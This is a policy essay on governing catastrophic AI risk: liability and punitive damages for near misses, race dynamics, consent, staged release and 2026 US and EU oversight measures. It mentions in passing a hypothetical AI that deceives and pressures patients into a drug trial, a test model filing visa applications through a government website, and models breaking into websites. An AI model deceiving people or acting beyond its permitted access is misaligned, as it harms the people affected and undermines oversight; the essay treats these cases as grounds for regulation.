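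In a still larger catastrophe, the victims may have nobody to sue. Weil uses the term "practically non-compensable" for harms such as human extinction, disruption so severe that the legal system stops working, and damage that no company or insurer could pay for. A million deaths, at $10 million each, would come to $10 trillion. As Weil understands it, liability policies top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths. Even if the damages are easy to calculate, nobody can collect them, so the threat of a lawsuit stops influencing the developer.

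### A company can only lose what it has

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion in harm, a little less than half of what the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $50 billion. A developer worth $1.3 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1.3 billion, or 2.6% of the expected harm. It therefore releases the model for a gain of $2 billion.

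Under the same full liability, the same developer refused to release the earlier risky model, which had a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The new model's expected harm is five times as high, but the developer's expected loss from it is only about an eighth as high.

The developer also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller. An emergency plan that limited the damage to $25 trillion would save the public an expected $25 billion but save the developer nothing, because the developer would go bankrupt either way. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about strict liability by comparing a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Shavell found that a negligence rule deters such companies better, but it can do so only if a court still exists to judge how careful they were.

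### Weil's charge for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for catastrophes before they happen. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, beyond compensation for the victim's loss. Together, these payments should equal the expected cost of the disasters for which nobody could sue.

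Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer was lucky in a sense, because the system revealed that it would deceive people in a way that hurt a few hundred rather than millions. He would make the developer pay for the risk it took as well as for the patients' injuries.

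For one victim, his formula is

award = N × (C₁ / C) × (E₁ / E)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. C₁ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and C is the ordinary compensation the developer should have expected to owe all victims. E₁ measures how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the victim's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E₁ is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, E₁ is 0.2. A chatbot that quotes the wrong train fare would add very little to the damages, because that error has little connection to a catastrophe. E is the average of E₁ across all the compensable harms the model might cause.

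In the $50 trillion example, N is $50 billion. Suppose the trial has a 10% chance of injuring 200 patients, each with a claim of $500,000. Their claims total $100 million, so C is 10% of that, or $10 million. If E₁ equals E, each patient would receive $50 billion × ($0.5 million / $10 million), or $2.5 billion, and the 200 patients would receive $500 billion in total. Since the chance of injury is 10%, the developer expects to pay $50 billion, which equals the expected harm of the catastrophe. The developer therefore won't release the model for a gain of $2 billion.

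A patient with a $500,000 injury needs far less than $2.5 billion, and Weil suggests that a legislature could send part of the money to an AI safety fund. The developer's incentives are the same whoever gets it.

### Could a company pay?

A $500 billion award is less than the developer's value of $1,300 billion, but more than twice the cash Anthropic had after its share sale. If the accident were less likely, the award would have to be larger.

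| Chance of a related accident | Damages each accident would have to carry ($ billion) | Most the developer could lose ($ billion) | Developer's average payment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 1,300 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 1,300 | 1.3 |

The developer bears the whole $50 billion only if the chance of a related accident is at least 3.8%. If the chance is 0.1%, the charge adds only $1.3 billion to the developer's expected loss. Its expected loss from the catastrophe was already $1.3 billion, so the total of $2.6 billion would still narrowly outweigh a gain of $2 billion.

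Weil worries that companies might eliminate small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. His formula prevents this up to a point. A developer that halves the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% saves nothing in punitive damages on average, because the damages for each accident double. But cutting the chance to 1% saves it an average of $37 billion, even if the catastrophe is as likely as before. So the scheme works worst for a model that causes few small accidents before a catastrophe. Weil accepts that other policies would have to deal with dangers that come without warning.

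The charge can still influence a company that could never pay it. A start-up worth $20 billion expects to lose only $20 million from a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If it also faces a 10% chance of a related accident that would bankrupt it, it expects to lose another $2 billion, which wipes out its gain.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance covering the worst harm a regulator estimates their model could do. The insurer would judge the risk more cautiously than the developer, which matters if the developer's executives think the danger is imaginary. But no insurer could cover $50 trillion, so for this model the requirement would amount to a ban. Insurers couldn't cover the $500 billion in punitive damages either, since that is fifty times the largest policies Weil describes, and California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages at all.

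### Would a court allow it?

Under current American law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Courts have also been reluctant to award a high multiple of the victim's compensation, according to LawAI, a research institute. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. A $500 billion punitive award to the trial patients would be 5,000 times their compensation. An award of nine times their compensation would be $900 million, and the developer would expect to pay $90 million, or 0.18% of the expected harm.

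In 1993 the court did uphold punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith and owed $10 million, whereas a jury under Weil's proposal might have to make a company that had meant no harm pay hundreds of billions.

Weil doesn't expect judges to make the change. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for cases where wrongdoers escape liability, but courts have not followed them. Weil has more hope for state legislatures, which could drop the recklessness requirement and warn companies in advance. That warning might also satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice.

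He asks less of the courts on strict liability. They could apply it by treating the most unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, as they already treat blasting. He thinks negligence is too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He likewise doubts that a court would find a developer negligent just for releasing a model that nobody knew how to make safe.

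Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take, and a British judge who wrote in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. He thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages. He seems to have the better argument on this point, and it helps Weil's scheme because the most alarming releases might count as reckless under existing law.

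His objection about evidence is harder for Weil to answer. A hosted developer keeps records that can connect its model to an accident, but victims may never find out which open-weight model a criminal used. Under strict liability, a developer that feared a $500 billion award would therefore have a reason to publish its weights.

### Who estimates the risk?

The award depends on N, which nobody can measure directly. If one expert put the chance of the $50 trillion harm at 0.01% and another at 1%, the trial patients would receive $50 billion under the first estimate and $5 trillion under the second.

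The rarest disasters can also account for most of the expected harm. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that could cause either of two disasters. The probability that it kills a million people is 0.01%, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is one in a million. At $10 million a life, the expected cost is $1 billion for the million deaths and $80 billion for the deaths of all eight billion people alive, without counting future generations. Nearly the whole damages award would therefore depend on the one-in-a-million figure, the harder of the two to check.

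Weil replies that juries already put a dollar value on harms like pain, after hearing experts on both sides. They could make large errors in single cases without spoiling the incentive, as long as they didn't consistently guess too high or too low. They would estimate how dangerous the developer should have believed that particular system was when it was released, which is easier than estimating the danger from AI in general. But errors average out only over many cases, and a company that has to pay $5 trillion can't wait that long.

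*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's best argument is that every policy against catastrophe needs some estimate of how likely one is, and that regulators must also know which precautions to order. That is true when deciding whether to ban a model. But requiring developers to guard their weights against theft makes sense whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% or 1%, so a regulator can often act on a much rougher estimate than a jury would need.

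### The developers would die too

There is a serious argument that lawsuits aren't needed to deter the very worst disasters, because an executive who risks human extinction also risks his own life and his children's. Fear of death doesn't depend on a court, and it affects an executive whose company is nearly worthless as much as one who runs a very large one.

But people who face the same risk can have very different stakes in taking it. Weil's example is a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The average gain to the company is $50 billion, and the average loss to the world is $80 billion. If the company has seven founders, the risk to their own lives comes to $70 when each life is valued at the regulators' figure. Even if they valued their lives a million times as highly, it would be $70 million.

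Most people would also survive most catastrophes. At $10 million a life, $50 trillion corresponds to five million deaths, or about one person in 1,600. If a disaster of that size had a 0.1% probability and killed people at random, a founder's chance of dying in it would be one in 1.6 million. The real chance may be lower, because rich people can often leave a dangerous place early.

An executive's fear also depends on his beliefs. Weil points out that people who don't accept the arguments for extinction risk won't feel this pressure, and names Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and that one of his colleagues put the odds of extinction from AI at more than 10%. Researchers there would share their managers' fate,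 yet they didn't all agree on what to do. When there are several developers, the most optimistic one may decide for everybody.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, countered that if the chance of extinction is above 10%, releasing the model is a terrible bet for the developer too, so the problem would be bad judgment more than a conflict of interest. Damages do little to correct bad judgment, though an insurer with a lower tolerance for risk might help.

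Even a developer that understands the danger may go ahead if it expects a competitor to. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, companies race when the market is above a certain size, even though building such a system has a negative expected value for them.

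A simple case with two developers shows how this can happen. The first to build the system gains 5, but once the system exists, the risk of disaster gives each developer an expected loss of 10. A developer that builds it alone ends up with −5 on average, so neither wants to start. But if one expects the other to build it, holding back leaves it with −10, while building too gives it an even chance of gaining the 5 and an average of −7.5. If each expects the other to build, both will, even though each would bear its own losses from a disaster and would prefer that neither built.

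People outside the companies also have no say. An airline passenger risks dying in the same crash as the pilot, but she chose to buy a ticket, and a public authority checked the pilot's licence. Someone who has never used an AI model could die in an AI catastrophe without making any comparable choice.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Developers often defend taking the risk by pointing to AI's benefits for everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses an economic model to examine how large a chance of extinction those benefits could justify. In the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as society uses it, and each year of use adds a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses when to stop, and the survivors keep the higher standard of living for good. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

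The rule is to stop using AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, here 10%/1%, or 10. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left and a life worth $10 million values each year at about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises with growth because richer people gain less from more consumption and have more to lose by dying. Under the rule, society should keep using AI until the ratio reaches 10.

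How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to her welfare however rich she is. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and her welfare cannot rise above a fixed limit.

| γ | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
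|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

Jones told his business school, Stanford GSB, that the one-in-three result was surprising. It also depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk falls to five, below the threshold of six, so society shouldn't use AI at all. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

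Unlimited wealth doesn't change the cautious results much. With γ at 2, welfare in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Welfare is 6 today, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. People would therefore accept a single gamble for infinite riches only if the chance of extinction was below one in seven, or about 14%. With γ at 1, welfare has no upper limit, so they would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty.

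Longer life is the important exception. Someone who already has enough to eat may gain little from a second house but a lot from another 40 years. If AI doubled a person's remaining 40 years to 80, and she cared only about how many years she could expect to live, she would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death. In Jones's model, longer lives can make large risks acceptable even with a lot of weight on the distant future. The hope of curing ageing is therefore a much stronger argument for taking risks than the hope of getting rich. But it matters whether the cure needs the dangerous system or a safer one could find it ten years later.

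In the basic model, everyone has the same income and shares the gains and the danger equally, so the size of the population cancels out. These assumptions remove most of the conflict between developers and the public. Jones acknowledges that people with different incomes would judge the gamble differently. With γ at 2 and an annual risk of 2%, an average American would refuse it. A person who consumes half as much values a year of life at only two and a half years of consumption. If her income grew with everyone else's, she would want to use AI for more than five years and accept about a 10% chance of extinction.

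By the same reasoning, billionaire founders should be the most cautious people, because more money does so little for them. This is the best version of the shared-fate argument. If they're willing to take the risk anyway, they may think it is small, hope for longer lives, or want something other than consumption, such as being the people who built the technology. We can't infer from any of these motives how much risk the poorer woman would accept, or whether the gains would reach her.

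### Consent to a risk

An average can justify a release that ruins some people to benefit others. If the $50 trillion model brought $60 billion in benefits, it would pass a test that only compares totals, even if all the benefits went to people in rich countries and most of the five million possible victims lived elsewhere.

Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. He considers exposing someone to risk acceptable only if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that is equitable and works to her advantage. Road traffic can meet this standard. Drivers endanger one another, but most people gain from being able to travel, and the same rules limit everyone. A factory that poisons one village's water to make cheap shoes for the rest of the country doesn't meet it, no matter how much everyone else benefits.

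AI as a whole may turn out to work to everyone's advantage even if a particular release doesn't, and a developer could defend the release on those grounds. A farmer who never uses a chatbot, for example, may still take a medicine that an AI system helped to find. But the risks and benefits must also be shared equitably. If the farmer gets slightly cheaper medicine and bears the same risk of death as a founder who gets billions, she can reasonably call the exchange unfair, even if she is a little better off overall.

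Some people would go further and demand actual consent from the people at risk. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would certainly help. It seems odd that a company should need less permission than a surgeon does when it endangers millions of strangers.

A surgeon needs only one patient's consent. If releasing a model required the consent of eight billion people, and each were 99.9999% likely to give it, about 8,000 would still refuse, and any one of them could stop the release. The same rule would forbid aircraft, chimneys and most new medicines. Robert Nozick asked a version of this question in 1974: how small does the chance of violating someone's rights have to be before an action is permissible? Universal consent can't justify holding a model back either, because patients whom the model would have helped may die as a result of the delay,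 and they didn't agree to it.

A common reply is that a fair procedure can replace everyone's consent. People don't approve each aircraft that flies over their house, but they may still have reason to accept the rules of aviation if whoever makes the rules has to listen to them, count their lives equally, explain decisions and correct mistakes. A person whose objection is overruled still bears the risk, but someone who profits from it can't impose it on her unchecked. AI companies' release decisions mostly fail this test, however conscientious the executives are, because the people exposed to the risk have no part in them.

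This reply is convincing for risks that a society can learn from. If a new aircraft crashes, regulators can ground the others, so people who accepted a mistaken rule get a chance to change it. A fair procedure offers much less protection against an irreversible harm, since the people who would want to correct the decision may be dead. The procedure may also exclude people who bear the risk. One country could vote to allow a dangerous open-weight release, but the weights would also reach countries that had held no vote, and none of them could recall the copies.

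## Should governments, auditors or the public share the decision?

If nobody can move a risk away from the people exposed to it, those people, or someone acting for them, could take part in the decision instead. Outsiders can have different degrees of power over a release. An adviser can warn the developer, but the developer can ignore the warning. Someone with a right to information can also find out what the developer knows. With stronger powers, an outsider can delay a release, veto it, or take a model off the market after people have started using it.

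Leaving the decision with the developer and charging it for the harm, as many economists would, can fail even when the developer can pay for all of it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), shows that this can happen because the developer and the regulator may honestly disagree about how dangerous the model is.

### When the developer thinks its model is safe

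In one economic model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or let a limited number of people try it first. The more people try it, the better the chance of finding out how harmful it is. After the trial, the system is either released to everyone or withdrawn. The developer is usually more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe how much more.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a million users, who each get $100 of value from it per period for two periods. The developer can charge them the full $100. If the model is harmful, each user's activity costs other people $10,200 per period. The regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so it expects $5,100 of harm per user per period, $5,000 more than the benefit.

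Releasing the model to everyone immediately would therefore be a bad mistake in the regulator's eyes. But finding out whether it is harmless is worth $50 million, because there is an even chance of being able to give a million people $100 each in the second period. Suppose 10,000 testers would settle the question for certain, and n testers would settle it with probability √(n/10,000). The regulator then wants the n that maximises

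$50,000,000 × √(n/10,000) − $5,000 × n

The answer is 2,500 testers. They give a 50% chance of settling the question, which is worth $25 million, at an expected cost of $12.5 million.

Suppose developer A thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is harmful, and developer B thinks there is a 0.5% chance. If the law makes them pay for all the harm afterwards, B expects to pay $51 per user and earn $100, so it releases the model to everyone. A expects to pay $1,020 per user, so it runs a test first. But it uses all 10,000 testers, because it thinks they are cheap and the results will probably be good.

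The regulator could instead charge $5,100 per user in advance, based on its own estimate, and drop the charge if the test shows that the model is harmless. Neither developer would then release the model to everyone without testing it. But both would still run too large a test, because a developer that expects the test to show that the model is harmless puts a higher value on running it.

| Rule | People who use A's model in the first period | People who use B's model in the first period |
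|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for actual harm | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Developer pays the regulator's estimate in advance | 8,100 | 9,900 |
| Regulator limits the test, then decides on release | 2,500 | 2,500 |

A different charge for each developer would solve this. A would have to pay $9,100 per tester, B $10,050, and a developer that agreed with the regulator only $5,100. But the regulator would have to ask developers what they believe, and each could get the lowest charge by pretending to be worried.

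A limit on the number of testers works without that information. The regulator allows 2,500 testers, then uses the results to decide whether to permit the full release. Both developers would sell as many licences as the limit allows, whatever they privately think of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that in their model this two-stage rule achieves the best possible outcome, judged by the regulator's estimate of the risk. The rule still works if a developer can't pay more than its sales revenue, whereas charging damages after the event doesn't.

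### What the two-stage rule assumes

The outcome depends on how accurate the regulator's estimate is. If B is right about the 0.5%, holding its model back costs people about $49 million in the first period alone. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume a single developer with no competitors, a regulator who wants only what is best for society, identical users, harm that grows in proportion to the number of users, and test results that everyone can see. They accept that damages may work better when the developer knows much more than the regulator and the two don't disagree much. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a confident developer knows more or is just optimistic.

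The second decision must also be able to undo the first. If a release is irreversible, as with open weights, only the first decision matters, and the regulator should allow the release only if it already expects more benefit than harm. A developer could still test a hosted version before publishing the weights.

We also learn little about rare events from small tests. If none of 2,500 testers causes an accident, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one user in 830 would. A million users could therefore still cause as many as 1,200 accidents. A catastrophe that takes years to develop might not show up in the test, and neither would attacks by criminals whom no developer would accept as testers.

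Guerreiro and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of limited release. Glasswing gave Anthropic time to learn about its cyber model, but the users were companies with good reason to behave well, so their experience was good evidence of how much the model helped defenders but much weaker evidence of what attackers would do with it.

### The White House commitment

No American authority has a general power to run the second stage. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page commitment to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an external auditor or evaluator make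 its own assessment. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

The commitment has no legal force. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by then.

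An auditor of this kind can get information and advise directors that a safeguard doesn't work, but it can't delay a launch. It assesses only whether the company's controls operate as intended, and they could do so even if the company intended to accept a 5% chance of disaster. The company also chooses its auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient.

### The order to disclose incidents

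In October the government seemed to go further. On the 8th, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the announcement as the group's first "action". According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the force called the requirement a national security obligation but didn't mention a penalty or any means of enforcement.

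The order's requirements soon became less clear. On October 17 the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as something the task force was still considering. In mid-November officials were still working on national standards for reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

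At the same meeting, officials urged government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. They hoped that companies would then report more. This reasonably answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for problems. But it also gives developers less reason to be careful, so the public would learn more about incidents but might also face more of them.

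California already has a firmer rule. Since January 2026, large developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can be fined if they don't. But these reports don't necessarily reach the victims.

### Early testing and embedded evaluators

An executive order Trump signed in June asks developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other partners get them. Hadas Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day period and that many companies wanted a shorter one. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency sets a secret threshold for which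 models qualify, and agencies help choose the partners who get a model early.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed using embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company and can see how it trains and tests its models. An ordinary tester may see only the finished product. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised independent evaluation before they signed the White House commitment.

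Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR, which is some evidence that giving outside evaluators access to company records would help. But an evaluator can do little more than an employee with the same worries if the company decides which records she sees, can end her contract at any time and must approve what she publishes.

The choice of evaluator is also political. Eastland reports that Trump's officials distrusted several of the groups best suited to the work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, many of whose supporters want slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An administration that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions could push companies towards a less demanding one, and the companies might not object.

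### Certificates in California, audits in Illinois

Several states have tried to make outside checks depend less on companies' goodwill. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have given certifiers some leverage, because refusing a certificate could have cost a developer a lot in court.

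It also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier. If one body requires three months of tests and another requires two weeks, the second will probably get more business. California's AB 1405, also in its 2025 version, would have required auditors to register with a state agency and allowed members of the public to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 likewise relies on outside audits of developers.

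State measures also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

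The European Union has the strongest formal power of any authority discussed here. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also demand documents and test the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that disobey. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

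Providers can release general-purpose AI models without the European Commission's approval, though they must notify it of the most capable ones and assess their risks. The Commission therefore needs to discover any danger quickly. Its authority also covers only the European market, and an order to withdraw an open-weight model wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | If the developer refuses |
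|---|---|---|
| White House commitment | Auditors inspect the company's controls and advise its board | No legal penalty |
| October incident order | Officials and victims learn of an incident afterwards | No stated penalty |
| June testing order | Agencies test a model for up to 30 days before its partners get it | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Specialists watch the work and advise | Bad publicity |
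| California's SB 813 (2025 version) | Certifiers refuse a certificate | It loses a defence in court |
| EU AI Act | The Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls a model | A fine |

None of these arrangements gives outsiders a general veto before release. The people who can block a release in advance still sit on the companies' own boards and committees, or on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

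### Anthropic's two disputes with the US government

Even without a licensing law, the American government put heavy pressure on Anthropic in 2026. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Tom's Hardware, the label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology.

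Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. The litigation was still unresolved in June.

The dispute shows that governments aren't always more cautious than companies. Anthropic wanted to keep a restriction that the Pentagon, its customer, wanted removed. It was using its control of the model to protect people who might come under surveillance and who had no say in the contract. But an elected government can fairly argue that a private company shouldn't decide how a country defends itself.

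The second dispute concerned export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology abroad. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that the administration imposed them "with little to no justification" earlier in 2026 on a leading AI company that the institute doesn't name.

Anthropic needed the government's approval to restore access to Mythos 5, so the government had a say over that model. But this doesn't prove that the export controls caused the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic's more widely available model. The controls could have caused it if Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, but a developer can also suspend a model because of a fault or its own doubts about the safeguards.

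### Would officials decide better?

The basic argument for public authority is that a government answers to many of the people a release might harm, while a developer answers mainly to its owners. A government can also bind every company in its territory. If two competing developers must both wait three months for testing, each has less reason to skip it to keep up with the other.

The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI itself says democratic governments should make decisions about AI safety, and that it wants compulsory testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder suspects that business interests also play a part, since a large company can afford tests that a small one can't, and strict rules might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. This possible motive is a good reason to look closely at the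 rules OpenAI proposes, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only liability, regulation and an end to the race will reduce the harm that Americans now bear from developers' unsafe decisions. The research group Data & Society says in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* that testing models in a laboratory before release isn't enough, and asks for checks along the whole chain of development and use. For example, a government test of the hospital's letter-sorting model might show that it misses 1% of urgent cases, but not that the hospital had told its nurse to stop reading the rest of the post.

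Officials usually know less about a model than the people who built it, so their authority may exist only on paper. CNA notes that companies often disclosed the incidents of 2026 weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Access to records and its own staff of testers would help a regulator, but it would still have only a few weeks to judge each new model, which the developer would have studied for months.

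The Cato Institute mainly objects that the executive can punish an AI company without a specific law, published criteria or a right of appeal. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could call a model dangerous because he dislikes its political answers. If the government never publishes its reasons, the company has nothing to challenge in court.

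Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also for Cato, calls the September commitment a positive step in many ways, so this isn't simply opposition to safety measures. In June, he had warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that giving officials a role in choosing early partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon dispute makes this a reasonable fear, but it also shows that courts can examine at least some of these measures, since Anthropic was able to sue.

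Cato's argument is strongest against powers that have no clear limits. A law could specify which test results justify a delay, require written reasons within ten days and let the company appeal to a judge. Officials could still abuse such a law, but they would have to do it in public. Developers' own cyber programmes have some of the same faults, but an applicant refused by one developer can apply to another, while an American company has no alternative to the US government.

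**Officials rarely bear the losses from their mistakes.** Suppose an official must decide whether to approve the valuable model described earlier, which would bring people $15 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm. If she approves it and the disaster happens, she will probably lose her job. If she blocks it, people miss out on an expected $5 billion in net benefits, but few of them will ever know. She therefore has a reason to refuse too often. An official whose president wants to win a race against China may instead approve too often.

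Like government officials, Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in a release, and the same worry about effort applies to both. But officials face different scrutiny. Legislators can question them, journalists can request their documents, and voters can remove the people who appointed them. These checks are slow, and secret thresholds or unpublished orders weaken them further.

Another gap in the present American arrangement is that nobody is clearly responsible for enforcing the September commitment. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing it. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force's main task is to write a report within 120 days. That puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027, and until then a victim of a careless test can't be sure which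 agency to complain to.

Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, where about 4% of the world's people live. One of the break-ins of 2026 hit an Australian government website, and Australians have no vote on how OpenAI tests its agents. Export controls can make their position worse if the controls keep a cyber model from Australian defenders and an attacker gets hold of a similar one.

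Governments could help by agreeing, for example, to warn one another about dangerous models or to let foreign experts see test results before a release that can't be undone. Guerreiro and colleagues consider international cooperation essential where harm crosses borders, but their model covers only one country, so it can't be used to work out how countries should settle disagreements about the risk.

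### Asking the public

Surveys suggest that many people want someone other than the companies to have the final say. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 adults across the United Kingdom in late 2024. Nearly nine in ten said it was important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product if it poses a risk of serious harm to the public.

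The wording makes it easy to agree because it mentions serious harm but not what people would lose. People might answer differently about a model that helps their own doctor and has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping a terrorist. The question is also about stopping a product already in use, so the answers don't show whether people want a government licence before every release. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten US voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, but that preference doesn't show who voters think should decide.

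A few developers have asked the public more detailed questions about how models should behave, but not about whether to release them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained an experimental model on the public's principles and later added one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries and changed some of its rules for ChatGPT as a result.

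Consultation has changed how released models behave, but apparently no developer has delayed or cancelled a release because a representative group of citizens asked it to. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o after protests, but the protesters were the model's users, who did not have to consider anyone else it might affect.

A randomly chosen panel would have trouble checking whether a model's chance of causing a disaster is 2% or 0.2%, and developers release new models too often for a panel to study each one. The panel could more usefully decide beforehand how much risk people should accept and for what benefit. Experts could then estimate a particular model's risk, and a regulator could compare their estimate with the panel's limit. For example, the panel might accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster for a model that would speed up cancer research, but only one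 in 100,000 for a better shopping assistant. The shopping assistant's developer would know what it had to prove before training the model. It would probably complain about the limit, and could do so to the panel in public.
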